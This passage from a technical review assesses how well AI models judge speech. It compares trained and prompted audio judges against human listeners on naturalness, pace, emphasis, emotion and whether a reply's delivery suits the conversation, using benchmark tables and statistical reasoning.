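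Huo and colleagues considered three MOS predictors, UTMOS, DNSMOS and NISQA, for detecting audible faults, and rejected all of them. UTMOS did no better than a baseline that knew only how common each label was, and NISQA scored below chance in a small listening study. Character error rate, however, was a useful hint about Japanese pronunciation. So when a recogniser's mistakes reflect an accent, they can provide evidence about how the voice sounds.

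After the first round of training, Huo and colleagues had the model write its own assessments and trained it to match the probabilities that a teacher model assigned to each word. They then used reinforcement learning to reward correct verdicts. The table shows accuracy on the overall choice, in per cent, with separate figures for comparisons on which at least 80% of listeners agreed.

| Judge | All | Listeners agreed | Listeners split |
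|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 62.4 | 67.7 | 55.0 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 67.6 | 74.1 | 58.3 |
| SpeechCritic, first round | 69.5 | 81.8 | 52.2 |
| SpeechCritic, all steps | 73.9 | 85.9 | 56.9 |
| One listener against the majority | 85.8 | 100 | 66.7 |

The listener figures are slightly inflated because each person's vote also counts towards the majority. The 100% and 66.7% follow directly from 3–0 and 2–1 votes. Even so, SpeechCritic is clearly less accurate than a single listener, and on split comparisons it is only a little better than guessing.

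Gemini 3.1 Pro without training scored 71.3% on 272 of the test comparisons, so SpeechCritic's advantage over it is within the margin of error. The human labels helped more with the separate qualities than with the overall choice. With the hints, Gemini's score on the five qualities rose from 42.3 to 48.5 on macro-F1, a measure that gives A, B and tie equal weight, but its overall accuracy showed no detectable change (71.3% to 69.9%). SpeechCritic's main achievement is bringing a 7-billion-parameter model to about the level of a much larger commercial one. Before training, the same model scored 13.1%, mostly because it answered "tie" when the task required a winner.

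SpeechCritic scored 85.9% where listeners agreed, higher than SpeechJudge's 77.2% on unanimous pairs. The tasks are too different for these scores to rank the two judges, and Huo and colleagues didn't test one against the other. On VOX-DUB, a public benchmark of commercial dubbing systems, versions of SpeechCritic trained with Spanish data averaged a macro-F1 of 38.7 to 38.8, below the 40.0 for Gemini 3.1 Pro and at least 57.0 for human raters.

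### Newer judges and better voices

Song and colleagues also tested judges from 2026 on their two sets of Chinese clips. One set has 400 easier pairs from SpeechJudge's own test set, and the other has 207 harder pairs from newer text-to-speech systems.

| Judge | SpeechJudge pairs (%) | Newer systems (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 79.8 | 67.3 |
| Qwen3.5-Omni | 79.8 | 67.6 |
| Qwen3-Omni | 80.4 | 58.3 |
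| SpeechJudge | 83.0 | 58.5 |
| UniSRM, another trained judge | 80.8 | 63.3 |

Gemini 3.1 Pro showed no visible improvement over Gemini 2.5 Flash on the Chinese pairs. It scored 79.8%, and the breakdown by language puts Gemini 2.5 Flash somewhere between 77 and 82%. Gemini 2.5 Flash's overall 69.1% also covers English and mixed-language pairs, so it is not comparable with Gemini 3.1 Pro's score.

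Every judge did worse on the newer systems, whose clips differ mainly in delivery. SpeechJudge went from the highest score in the table to almost the lowest, so its advantage didn't carry over to voices unlike those in its training data. Developers who rely on a trained judge would need to recheck it against listeners whenever the speech systems improve.

Ten annotators compared each of the harder pairs, and Song and colleagues kept a pair only if at least seven chose the same clip. A randomly chosen annotator would therefore match the final label at least 70% of the time. None of the judges reached 70%, although with 207 pairs the best two are within the margin of error.

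## Can audio-native judges hear differences in pace, emphasis and style?

Every judge in Song and colleagues' test did worse on clips that differed mainly in delivery. One possible reason is that the judges couldn't detect the differences. Detecting a difference is simpler than judging whether a delivery suits the situation, and it is easier to test because the answer to "which clip is faster?" doesn't depend on taste.

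### Five qualities, 5,175 pairs

*ParaPairAudioBench*, published in June 2026, uses pairs of human recordings from public collections. The judge receives two clips and an instruction, such as to whisper, speak at a certain pace, stress a particular word, or sound like a child or a woman. It picks the clip that follows the instruction better or answers "tie".

A pair has a winner if only one clip has the requested quality, and is a tie if both clips have it or neither does. In every emphasis tie, neither clip has the requested emphasis, because it is hard to verify that two speakers stressed a word equally. Pace has no ties, because two readings with the same speed label still differ in rhythm. Ties make up half the pairs for style, age and gender, and 445 of the 860 pairs for emphasis.

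Each model judged every pair in both orders. Six people judged a sample of 250 pairs, 50 for each quality. The table shows accuracy in per cent. The last row gives the constant-answer baseline, calculated from the pair counts.

| Judge | Pace | Emphasis | Style | Gender | Age | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 91.0 | 85.7 | 85.7 | 80.7 | 52.7 | 79.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 88.9 | 49.7 | 48.5 | 64.2 | 56.5 | 61.5 |
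| Kimi-Audio-7B | 76.0 | 42.9 | 45.9 | 58.6 | 27.5 | 50.2 |
| GPT-4o Audio | 77.6 | 43.8 | 36.4 | 39.3 | 34.9 | 46.4 |
| Qwen2.5-Omni-7B | 61.9 | 36.7 | 35.8 | 47.4 | 38.1 | 44.0 |
| SpeechJudge | 48.0 | 32.9 | 32.6 | 29.9 | 25.8 | 33.8 |
| Constant answer | 50.0 | 51.7 | 50.0 | 50.0 | 50.0 | 50.3 |

The five models scored an average of 32 percentage points below people. Gemini 2.5 Flash did best, at 17.7 points below, and was the only model whose average clearly beat giving the same answer every time. It nearly matched people on pace and scored slightly higher than they did on age, but people found age hard to judge and often disagreed about it (a kappa of 0.365, compared with 0.67 across all five qualities).

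### Winners where people hear a tie

Most of Gemini's deficit comes from ties. The next table separates tied pairs from pairs with a winner and averages accuracy over the four qualities that have both kinds.

| Judge | Pairs with a winner (%) | Ties (%) |
|---|---|---|
| People | 84 | 69 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 81 | 29 |
| GPT-4o Audio | 67 | 10 |
| Kimi-Audio-7B | 63 | 25 |
| SpeechJudge | 58 | 3 |
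| Qwen2.5-Omni-7B | 49 | 30 |

When one clip fit the instruction better, Gemini was only about 3 points less accurate than people. On ties, it was 40 points less accurate. It usually named a winner even when both speakers were whispering, or neither was. The gap between Gemini and human raters therefore depends heavily on how many ties a test contains, and would look small on a benchmark with few ties.

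The averages don't show some differences between the qualities. Gemini was nearly level with people on gender when there was a winner (84.9% against 86.0%), but 13 points behind on emphasis (82.3% against 95.3%). GPT-4o Audio recognised 3.8% of style ties, while people recognised 85.3%.

### Why the naturalness judge came last

SpeechJudge had learned to pick the more natural of two synthetic clips, and *ParaPairAudioBench* suggests that this skill doesn't transfer to judging specific qualities. That seems likely, because both clips in the benchmark's pairs are human recordings, and naturalness is little help in telling which speaker is older or faster. A preference for natural speech could even make judgments worse when the instruction calls for something unusual, such as a whisper.

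SpeechJudge's training also seems to have discouraged it from declaring ties. Zhang and colleagues removed ties from the data before training it. Qwen2.5-Omni-7B, the model they started from, recognised 54.9% of gender ties and 38.2% of age ties in this test, while SpeechJudge recognised 1.6% and 3.9%.

On pace, SpeechJudge scored 48.0%, no better than guessing between the two clips, while the untrained Qwen model scored 61.9%. Reluctance to call a tie can't explain SpeechJudge's result, because the pace comparisons have no ties. SpeechJudge also tended to choose the second clip, which lowers accuracy when each pair appears in both orders.

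### Did the words mislead the judges?

In some *ParaPairAudioBench* pairs, both speakers say the same sentence. Gemini 2.5 Flash matched 83.8% of the style labels for these pairs, but only 36.6% when the sentences differed. People scored about 86% and 85%. The paper concludes that the models rely too much on the words when they judge style. This is plausible given the results of *Do Audio LLMs Really LISTEN, or Just Transcribe?* (2025), in which models asked to name a speaker's emotion tended to answer "neutral" when the words were neutral, whatever the voice sounded like.

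But ties probably account for most of Gemini's drop. The overall style scores imply that about a quarter of the style pairs used matching sentences. SpeechJudge recognised only 1.7% of all style ties, so if half of the matching pairs had been ties, it could have scored at most about 53% on them. It scored 65.6%, so fewer than half were ties. The human results also fit this explanation, since people scored 86.0% both on matching sentences and on pairs with a winner, and 85.3% both on different sentences and on ties.

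These figures suggest that every style pair with matching sentences had a winner. If so, among pairs with a winner, Gemini's accuracy fell only from 83.8% to about 74% when the sentences differed, and GPT-4o Audio's rose from 66.2% to about 72%. The average over the five models hardly changed, so this comparison is weak evidence that different words confuse the judges.

For emphasis, the pattern was reversed, with Gemini scoring 43.5% when the sentences matched and 56.4% when they differed. *ParaPairAudioBench* attributes this to the rhythm of the surrounding sentence, which may make a stressed word easier to notice. A difference in the share of ties between the two conditions could also contribute.

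### Smaller differences and a plain prompt

In 2025, Manakul and colleagues tested GPT-4o-Audio on detecting pronunciation, pace and speaker identity. For pronunciation, they paired 200 dictionary recordings with the same words spoken by GPT-4o-Audio, and the judge decided whether the pronunciations matched. For pace, it picked the faster of two clips by the same speaker, on 187 pairs. The faster clip was the one with more phonemes (speech sounds) per second. For speaker identity, it decided whether two clips came from the same person, on 200 pairs.

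With a plain prompt, GPT-4o-Audio scored 46.0% on pronunciation, 46.9% on pace and 61.5% on speaker identity, where guessing would give 50%. People scored 69.5%, 77.8% and 83.0% respectively.

The result for pace looks very different from GPT-4o Audio's 77.6% in *ParaPairAudioBench*. The differences in speed were probably larger in that test, because the clips came from recordings labelled by speed, and both speakers read the same sentence. People also did better on it, scoring 91.0%. The model seems able to detect an obvious change of pace but not the ordinary variation in one person's speech.

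### Joining the clips

In the plain prompt, a line of text introduces each clip, so the model has to compare sounds across a break in the audio. Manakul and colleagues thought that a continuous recording might be easier to process, and they tried several ways of joining clips. The fullest version works as follows:

1. Take four pairs with known answers and join all eight clips into one recording, with a pause or a tone to mark the boundaries.
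2. List the correct answers in text after the recording.
3. Add a ready-made reply in which the model appears to acknowledge the examples.
4. Join the two test clips into a second recording and ask the question.

The table compares this with simpler prompts. The last column also includes the three voice-quality datasets from the previous section.

| Prompt | Pronunciation (%) | Pace (%) | Speaker identity (%) | All six tasks (%) |
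|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 46.0 | 46.9 | 61.5 | 60.2 |
| Plain, with a recogniser's transcript | 46.5 | 41.9 | 53.5 | 58.5 |
| Plain, with the correct text | 63.0 | 39.1 | 51.8 | 59.1 |
| Four examples, no clips joined | 46.5 | 53.6 | 59.5 | 60.2 |
| Test clips joined, no examples | 66.0 | 54.2 | 64.0 | 65.4 |
| Test clips joined, four separate examples | 63.5 | 63.7 | 59.0 | 63.5 |
| Test clips and four examples joined | 66.5 | 55.3 | 70.0 | 66.9 |
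| People | 69.5 | 77.8 | 83.0 | 76.2 |

Joining the two test clips raised the model's accuracy on pronunciation by 20 points, which brought it close to human accuracy. Adding the four examples barely improved it further. The examples helped more with speaker identity, raising accuracy from 64.0% to 70.0%, still 13 points below human accuracy.

The fullest version still reached only 55.3% on pace, and using six or eight examples lowered this to about 51%. One other combination reached 63.7%, but it was the best of many prompts tested on only 187 pairs, so its score may be partly due to luck. Manakul and colleagues also chose their preferred prompt by its results on the same pairs, which probably makes its 66.9% average slightly too high.

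The benefit may not extend to other tests. *ParaPairAudioBench* reports that joining the two clips made no substantial difference to accuracy there.

Transcripts didn't help on average. Even the correct text helped only with pronunciation, perhaps because it identified the intended word. Accuracy on pace fell, which is surprising, since a judge could in principle estimate speed from the word count and clip length. GPT-4o-Audio evidently didn't do this reliably.

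### Which word did the speaker stress?

Emphasis is a brief change in loudness, pitch or duration, so a judge can follow the general tone of a sentence and still miss it. *StressTest* (2025) tests whether models can tell what a speaker meant by stressing a particular word. For example, in "I didn't take your bag", stress on "I" suggests that someone else took it, and stress on "your" suggests that the speaker took a different bag. On two datasets, Gemini 2.5 Pro chose the right meaning in 77.5% and 72.7% of cases, compared with 92.6% and 89.6% for individual people. Most of the other models scored close to chance.

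A judge has a harder task when it must find the stressed words itself. In *Diagnose, Then Refine* (2026), professional annotators and several models marked stresses and pauses in 200 pairs of neutral and expressive clips. Gemini 3 Pro came closest to the annotators, but its F1 score for pauses was only 0.532. F1 combines the share of the annotators' marks that the model found with the share of the model's marks that were right, and a perfect score is 1.

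People don't agree closely on this task either. In *Knowing What to Stress* (2026), three listeners marked every stressed word in 50 synthetic clips, and their agreement, measured by Fleiss' kappa (a version of kappa for more than two raters), was 0.36. A judge's verdict on one named word is therefore easier to check against listeners than a list of every stressed word in a sentence.

### Newer models

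Newer models can detect some basic differences that older ones miss. Li, Dong and Vesal (2026), in *Do Audio LLMs HEAR Pain?*, made two exaggerated versions of each recording, for example one with raised pitch and one with lowered pitch. The model had to identify which version was higher, louder or more variable. One of the five properties they changed was spectral tilt, the balance between low and high frequencies, which affects how bright a voice sounds. The table gives accuracy in per cent, and guessing would score 50%.

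| Judge | Pitch | Loudness | Spectral tilt | Variation in pitch | Variation in loudness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 100 | 100 | 100 | 97 | 97 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 100 | 96 | 93 | 87 | 38 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 92 | 90 | 91 | 72 | 48 |
| Qwen3-Omni-30B | 83 | 95 | 91 | 51 | 36 |
| gpt-realtime | 57 | 54 | 56 | 52 | 42 |
| Qwen2.5-Omni-7B | 60 | 52 | 44 | 49 | 49 |

Gemini 3.1 Pro did well on four of the five properties. Both Gemini and Qwen3-Omni scored significantly below chance on variation in loudness, meaning they more often chose the clip with steadier loudness. Speakers stress words partly through loudness, so this weakness could also affect judgements of emphasis, but Li and colleagues didn't test emphasis or pace. The changes they tested were much larger than those a judge would usually evaluate, so Gemini's high scores don't show that it can detect subtle ones.

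The older models may have failed even though they had the sound information. Li and colleagues could recover about half of the variation in pitch between recordings from the final layers of Qwen2.5-Omni-7B, yet the model could barely tell which of two clips was higher in pitch. Peng and Nuchged (2026), in *Represented but Ignored*, found the same mismatch in four open models asked to recognise emotions or tell questions from statements. The researchers could read the correct category from the model's late layers in eight of 11 combinations of model and task, but in seven of those eight, the model used the voice less than an equivalent written cue when answering. Altering the internal signal shifted the answers in the expected direction. *Heard but Not Heeded* (2026) also reports that audio models encode delivery strongly but often don't use it.

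Written measurements can partly make up for this. Li and colleagues gave models two clips of one person reading the same sentence and asked which was recorded when the speaker was in more pain. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 52.4% from the audio, 82.2% when the prompt also listed measurements such as pitch and loudness, and 89.4% from the measurements without the audio. The researchers had picked measurements that were linked to pain in the same dataset and explained each one in the prompt, so the gain may be smaller for other qualities. Still, the result supports the idea behind cue-annotated transcripts, that a model may reason better about a voice from numbers than from its sound.

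### Training a judge on requested voices

Training can also make a model use the sound. For the second stage of SageLM's training, Ge and colleagues created pairs of synthetic replies to requests for an emotion, a male or female voice, or a cartoon character's voice. Some requests combined emotion and gender. In others, the user's words only implied a suitable emotion. The table compares SageLM with the model it was built from. It gives accuracy first and half-credit agreement second, both in per cent.

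| Requested quality | Qwen2.5-Omni-7B, prompted | SageLM |
|---|---|---|
| Emotion | 39.5 / 51.5 | 95.8 / 97.9 |
| Gender | 40.9 / 49.3 | 98.6 / 99.3 |
| Cartoon voice | 43.4 / 56.6 | 99.3 / 99.7 |
| Implied emotion | 35.1 / 49.5 | 97.3 / 98.7 |
| Emotion and gender together | 28.4 / 51.6 | 82.7 / 91.4 |

The prompted model was right on about 40% of the pairs that tested a single quality. Its half-credit agreement was higher, but close to the 50% that a judge would get at minimum by always answering "tie". The other prompted open models did no better overall.

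SageLM made few errors, and in all of them it either picked a winner in a tied pair or called a tie when one voice was right. In every row, its half-credit agreement exceeds its accuracy by half its error rate, which is possible only if it never picked the opposite winner. The errors were most common when it judged emotion and gender together.

SageLM would probably score lower on other speech. The test pairs come from the same dataset as the training pairs, and Ge and colleagues made both the same way. A speech synthesiser may make speech sound sad in much the same way every time, with a similar drop in pitch and pace. SageLM could learn to recognise that pattern without learning the many other ways people or other synthesisers sound sad.

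The recipe also leaves out comparisons between similar emotions. When the request was for a happy voice, the wrong reply was neutral, sad, fearful or angry, but never surprised, which the recipe grouped with happy. People checked the test labels, but these originally came from the synthesiser's settings, not from independent judgements of how the clips sounded. A stronger test would use recorded speech, or a synthesiser that played no part in the training, and ask listeners which emotion they heard.

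## Can either judge tell whether the delivery suits the situation?

A judge that can recognise a sad voice may still be unable to tell whether sadness is appropriate. To do that, it has to work out what the situation calls for, hear how the assistant delivered its reply, and compare the two. If a user says her father is in hospital, her words alone show that the assistant should sound sympathetic. But if she says "I got my results back today", her voice may be the only sign of whether she wants congratulations or comfort.

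A cascaded judge receives only the words, and even an audio-native judge can fail at any of the three steps. If it got each step right 85% of the time, independently of the others, it would get all three right only 61% of the time.

### Requested styles and role-play

*Audio-Aware Large Language Models as Judges for Speaking Styles* (Chiang, Wang and colleagues, June 2025) reports the most favourable result for audio-native judges. It tested four speech models on two tasks. In the first, the models read 20 sentences in a requested style, such as a sobbing voice that fades until the last word is barely audible. In the second, each model played both characters in 20 scenes, including one between a couple about to be separated for more than a year. The judges heard up to a minute of each scene.

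Four native English speakers rated each task from 1 to 5. GPT-4o-Audio (December 2024) and Gemini 2.5 Pro followed nearly the same instructions, and each judge's score combined five separate answers. The table shows the average Pearson correlation between pairs of raters over 80 recordings.

| Pair of raters | Requested style | Role-play |
|---|---|---|
| Two people | 0.596 | 0.253 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro and one person | 0.640 | 0.319 |
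| GPT-4o-Audio and one person | 0.355 | 0.305 |

Gemini agreed with individual people slightly better than they agreed with each other. This is easy to achieve because one person's scores contain a lot of individual error. If the raters are interchangeable, a judge that always gave the average opinion of a very large panel would correlate with one person at the square root of the human–human correlation. That square root is 0.77 for requested styles and 0.50 for role-play, and Gemini's correlations were well below both.

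Large differences between the four speech models could also produce some of the correlation. Suppose a judge ignored the recordings and gave every clip the average human score for the model that produced it. The published averages and standard deviations imply that its correlation with one person on requested styles would be between 0.33 and 0.40. GPT-4o-Audio did no better than that, but Gemini did much better, so it must have distinguished good clips from bad ones by the same model.

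On role-play, the same calculation gives about 0.4, which is higher than either judge's result. The human raters gave the two GPT-4o models averages of 3.39 and 3.29, and gave Qwen2.5-Omni and Step-Audio 2.40 and 2.28. A judge could match the human scores fairly well just by recognising which pair a model belonged to. The comparison is a little unfair to the judges, since they weren't given the human averages, but it leaves little evidence that they could tell which scenes a model had performed well.

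The ratings also depend partly on the words. A reading that adds or omits words gets a 1, whatever its style. Chiang and colleagues noticed that Qwen2.5-Omni and Step-Audio sometimes said the word "sigh" instead of sighing, a mistake that a transcript would show. In role-play, a 1 or 2 means the model failed at the task or wrote poor dialogue, and only scores of 3 to 5 depend on the delivery. A transcript-only judge might therefore have done reasonably well, but the study didn't include one.

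Only role-play really tests whether the delivery suits the situation. When the prompt asks for a sobbing voice, the judge can compare the clip with a written description. In role-play, it has to decide, for example, how a husband would sound on the night before his wife leaves. Both people and judges agreed much less on role-play.

### The same dialogues as sound and as annotated text

Two months later, *MTalk-Bench* (Du, Huang and colleagues, 2025) tested judges on longer conversations, with native English speakers recording most of the user's side. The test covers content, delivery, and background sounds such as alarms. For delivery, judges assess both whether the assistant understood the user's tone and whether its own tone was suitable.

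Listeners and judges used two formats to evaluate replies from ten speech models and replies recorded by people. In pairwise comparisons, they chose the better of two replies, and the results were converted into Elo ratings, as used in chess. In the other format, they marked each reply against seven to nine yes-or-no criteria. After quality checks, Du and colleagues kept about 1,600 human evaluations in each format.

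The judges evaluated the replies once from the audio and once from transcripts with notes such as "[laughs]". Du and colleagues report that agreement with listeners on delivery and background sounds fell to almost zero in some cases when the judges used the audio, but that the rank correlation was often above 0.85 when they used the annotated transcripts.

The next table gives Spearman correlations between the judges' and listeners' rankings, calculated from the published scores of all 11 entries. The scores appear to come from the judges that heard the audio.

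| Judge | Format | Content | Delivery | Background sounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Pairwise | 0.93 | 0.32 | 0.09 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Criteria | 0.95 | 0.42 | 0.77 |
| GPT-4o Realtime | Pairwise | 0.79 | 0.64 | 0.26 |
| GPT-4o Realtime | Criteria | 0.96 | 0.37 | 0.77 |
| Qwen-Omni-Turbo | Pairwise | 0.28 | 0.61 | 0.42 |
| Qwen-Omni-Turbo | Criteria | 0.87 | 0.85 | 0.60 |

Gemini and GPT-4o consistently agreed with human listeners more on content than on delivery. The near-zero result is less typical. It comes from pairwise comparisons of replies to conversations with background sounds, where the same judge reached 0.77 when it had specific criteria to check.

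These figures are imprecise because there are only 11 entries. The approximate 95% confidence interval for Gemini's 0.09 runs from −0.54 to 0.65. Elo ratings can also rank entries that the judge has barely separated. Gemini's delivery ratings for four entries were between 980 and 984, and one verdict between two similar models moves each rating by about 2 points.

Qwen-Omni-Turbo's 0.85 correlation with listeners on delivery also overstates how well it distinguishes among entries. It scored seven of the 11 between 79.5 and 80.7 out of 100. The correlation is high mainly because it gave the weakest entries lower scores, as listeners did.

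Gemini's poor result on delivery comes largely from two models. Gemini ranked Kimi-Audio first, while listeners ranked it eighth, and it ranked Qwen-Omni-Turbo ninth, while listeners ranked it second. These two disagreements account for about two-thirds of the squared rank differences. GPT-4o Realtime also put Kimi-Audio first. On background sounds, listeners placed the replies recorded by people joint third, but all three judges placed them last or second to last.

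### What the annotations give away

A note such as "[laughs]" gives the judge information it would otherwise have to get from the audio. It also signals that the laugh matters, because whoever wrote it chose to include it. The high correlations therefore show that a language model can judge delivery from a good description, but not that a text-based system could produce one.

The user's side of these conversations already had suitable notes, because two annotators had added expressive cues to the scripts and a third had settled their differences before the speakers acted out the scripts. The assistants' replies had no such script, so a person or another program has to listen to each reply to annotate it. A developer who pays people to do this saves little by using an automatic judge afterwards.

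Programs can supply the descriptions more cheaply, as they do for TRACE, but less reliably. In *Style Amnesia* (2025), people and three automatic judges assessed whether generated speech had the required emotion. The most reliable of the three, the emotion classifier Emotion2vec-Large, had a kappa of only 0.476 with the human majority. For accents, the specialised classifier Voxlect reached 0.809 and beat Gemini 2.5 Pro. A cue-annotated transcript may therefore describe a speaker's accent much more reliably than her emotion.

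### Same words, different tone of voice

Neither of the two studies of audio-native judges rules out the possibility that the words helped the judges. In *Do Audio Language Models Use Paralinguistic Evidence?*, Miller, Chandra and Saligrama (2026) designed a test that does. They took 189 sentences that suit several moods and used a speech synthesiser to produce each one with two different emotions, such as anger and sadness. They then wrote two replies to each sentence, each suited to one of the emotions without naming it.

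The judge hears one version of the sentence and both replies, and picks the more suitable reply. A transcript-only judge would get the same words for both versions. If it picked the same reply each time, it would be right once and wrong once, so it can't score above 50% except by luck.

In an easier format, the judge hears both versions of the sentence and matches each to its reply. Random guessing would again score 50%. The table shows percentage accuracy when the prompt told the judge to consider only the tone of voice.

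| Judge | One version | Both versions |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 65.3 | 91.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 60.1 | 86.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 59.0 | 74.0 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 58.7 | 83.1 |
| GPT-4o | 53.8 | 55.9 |
| Qwen2.5-Omni-7B | 47.1 | 54.1 |

The Gemini models were good at matching the versions but much worse when they heard only one, which is how a developer would normally use them. Without the instruction about tone, Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy on a single version was 55.2%, and no other judge did better. Gemini 2.5 Pro's 86.0% is less certain than the other results because it covers only 93 of the 189 sentences.

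Some drop is to be expected, because hearing both versions provides more evidence. In a simple model from signal detection theory, a judge's impression of each recording varies randomly around the true emotion. If the average impressions of the two emotions are $d$ standard deviations apart and the judge has no preference for either reply, its accuracies are

$$p_{\text{one}} = \Phi\!\left(\frac{d}{2}\right), \qquad p_{\text{both}} = \Phi\!\left(\frac{d}{\sqrt{2}}\right),$$

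where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. A judge with 91% accuracy on both versions should then reach about 83% on one. Gemini 3 Pro reached 65%, so the missing evidence explains less than a third of its drop.

A preference for the wording of one reply could explain much of the rest. When the judge has both versions, this preference doesn't help it match them to the replies, because it must assign one reply to each version. With only one version, it can pick the reply it prefers. Gemini 3 Pro would score 65.3% if it matched the reply to the voice for 31% of the sentences and chose the same reply in both versions for the other 69%.

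Miller and colleagues had Claude Haiku 4.5 rate the wording of all the replies to check whether one reply in each pair was simply better. They concluded that the pairs were balanced, but the median difference within a pair was 1 point out of 5 for both relevance and naturalness. That difference could be enough to sway a judge that makes little use of the voice.

The correct answers come from the emotions Miller and colleagues requested from the synthesiser, not from listeners' preferences. Five people each tried 50 of the items with one version, and their accuracy ranged from 62 to 100%, with the lowest scores coming from non-native English speakers. Some people did no better than Gemini 3 Pro, but careful native listeners did much better.

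The synthetic speech doesn't seem to explain the judges' failures. Miller and colleagues had used it to replace the original dataset's recordings of human actors, because the emotions in those were often unclear. When they put the recordings back, each judge's pattern of successes and failures stayed nearly the same.

### Failures to hear and failures to judge

Miller and colleagues also tested the steps separately. They asked each judge to pick which of two emotions it heard. Then they gave it the transcript with the true emotion written beside it and asked it to choose a reply. In a third test, they replaced the true emotion with the judge's own answer from the first test. The table gives accuracy in per cent for the prompts that told the judge to consider only the tone.

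| Judge | Recognises the emotion | Chooses the reply: true emotion in text | Chooses the reply: own answer in text | Chooses the reply: audio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 76.5 | 96.6 | 74.3 | 65.3 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 77.2 | 96.6 | 77.0 | 58.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 82.0 | 94.3 | 78.4 | 60.1 |
| GPT-4o | 59.0 | 92.6 | 56.1 | 53.8 |
| Qwen2.5-Omni-7B | 57.4 | 84.7 | 52.6 | 47.1 |

The last three columns separate each judge's errors by source. When given the true emotion in writing, GPT-4o chose the wrong reply only 7 times in 100. Its error rate rose by 37 points when it used its own answers about the emotion, and by 2 more when it worked directly from audio. Nearly all its errors therefore come from failing to recognize the emotion in the user's voice, such as anger.

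Gemini 2.5 Pro lost 6 points when choosing a reply based on the true emotion, another 16 from misidentifying the emotion, and another 18 from working directly from audio. So even when it could identify the emotion, it often failed to use it. Some of the 18-point loss may instead have come from the replies, which were spoken in the audio test but written in the others.

Miller and colleagues measure this failure differently, by counting the items on which a judge recognised the emotion and chose the right reply when given the true label, but chose the wrong reply when given the audio. This happened on 26% of all items for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 19% for Gemini 3 Pro. Gemini 3 Pro's failures made up 26% of the items on which it had passed both simpler tests.

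Lucky guesses probably inflate those figures. Gemini 3 Pro scored 76.5% when choosing between two emotions, which is what a judge would score if it recognised the emotion in 53% of items and guessed the rest. Nearly a third of its correct answers would then be lucky, and it would have to guess the reply on those items too. Guessing those replies would produce failures on about 15% of the items whose emotion it had got right, more than half the reported rate. The comparison between the last two columns of the table is better evidence because both include the lucky guesses.

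All 11 judges in the study did better when they first named the emotion and then chose a reply from text. The gain was 18 points for Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash, and less than 1 point for GPT-4o mini. A developer could use this two-step method as a hybrid judge that needs only one model. However, the task was easier than it would be in practice, because the judges chose between two emotions and knew that one was correct.

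The wording of the prompt mattered even when the judge was given the true emotion as text. Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy fell from 96.6% to 82.8% when the prompt didn't include an instruction to focus on tone. Without that instruction, it apparently treated the emotion label as one consideration among several.

### When the mood changes during a conversation

In a harder version of the test, the judge has to work out why a user is upset. Miller and colleagues produced 500 pairs of conversations. Both conversations in a pair have the same words, but the user's mood changes at a different point in each. In one pair, the user asks for a cheap seafood restaurant and the assistant can't find any. Later, she asks whether a guesthouse has clean bathrooms and gets an unclear answer. The right reply apologises for the failed search if she sounds flustered from the restaurant exchange onwards, and for the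 answer about the bathrooms if she sounds cheerful until the end.

Five people scored between 88 and 92% on samples of these conversations. No judge scored above 55% when given only one version, even after the prompt explained that the user's mood would change and that the cause mattered. When the judges were given both versions, the same explanation raised Gemini 3 Flash's score from 53.6% to 79.4%, but GPT-4o's stayed close to chance.

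Here, Gemini 3 Pro struggled mainly to judge which reply suited the user's emotion. When asked to label each user turn with one of two emotions, it was right 88.9% of the time. But it chose the right reply only 70.3% of the time when it read the conversation with the true emotion beside every turn. Its accuracy fell to 61.9% with its own labels and to 51.6% with audio. So neither better hearing nor accurate cue-annotated transcripts would be enough to make it a good judge of these conversations.

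Gemini 3 Pro has trouble when it must connect a change of tone to something the assistant said several turns earlier. Conversation length is probably not the cause. In an earlier set, where the user's final turn was enough to identify the right reply, the model scored 77.6% with the whole conversation and 75.4% with only that turn.

### Telling the judge what to listen for

Some benchmarks avoid part of this problem by telling the judge what the user's voice conveys. *SpeechParaling-Bench* (Liu, Yin and colleagues, 2026) uses Gemini 3 Pro to compare each assistant's spoken reply with one from a fixed baseline. The judge hears both replies, but it receives the user's request as a transcript with a list of the relevant qualities, such as the user's age or emotion. It can then decide which reply suits a child or an upset user without having to detect the age or emotion from the user's voice.

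This should make the judge more reliable, given how well the Gemini models chose replies when they had the true emotion in text. But it works only on a benchmark whose designers know what each user's voice is meant to convey, and a developer who wants to judge real conversations doesn't have that information.

The judge gave Qwen3-Omni-Realtime 6.75% of the available points against its rival when English requests specified how to read a sentence, but 48.57% when it had to respond to a user's situation. One possible explanation is that Qwen is much better at conversation than at following instructions about delivery. Another is that it won many of the conversational comparisons on content despite poor delivery, since the assistants choose their own words in conversation and the judge rates relevance alongside naturalness and delivery. Distinguishing these explanations would require separate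 human ratings of content and delivery.

### Why the studies disagree

Three of these studies tested Gemini 2.5 Pro, and its results range from better than a single human rater to barely above chance. The model has the same name in all three, so most of the variation must come from differences between the tasks.

| Task | How the judge learns what is suitable | Could the words alone help? | Gemini 2.5 Pro's result |
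|---|---|---|---|
| Requested style | Written description of the style | Yes | Correlation of 0.640 with one person |
| Role-play | Written description of the scene | Yes | Correlation of 0.319 with one person |
| Delivery in conversation, pairwise | The conversation | Yes | Rank correlation of 0.32 with listeners |
| Same words, different emotion | The user's voice | No | 60.1% correct, with chance at 50% |

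The results get worse as the judge has to infer more. However, the figures are not on a common scale, and the correlations would change with a different set of speech models. Chiang and colleagues included two models that listeners clearly preferred in role-play. Du and colleagues instead paired models with similar ratings for their human comparisons. They found that judges agreed closely with listeners when two models' ratings were far apart, and much less when the ratings were close.

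The results also depend on which model is the judge. GPT-4o was far behind Gemini 2.5 Pro on requested styles and close to chance in every audio test by Miller and colleagues. It did better only on delivery in pairwise comparisons, where its correlation was higher (0.64 against 0.32), but with 11 entries that difference could easily be chance. Conclusions about audio judges based on GPT-4o alone would therefore be too pessimistic about Gemini. Gemini's results on requested styles, in turn, are too optimistic a guide to most other uses.

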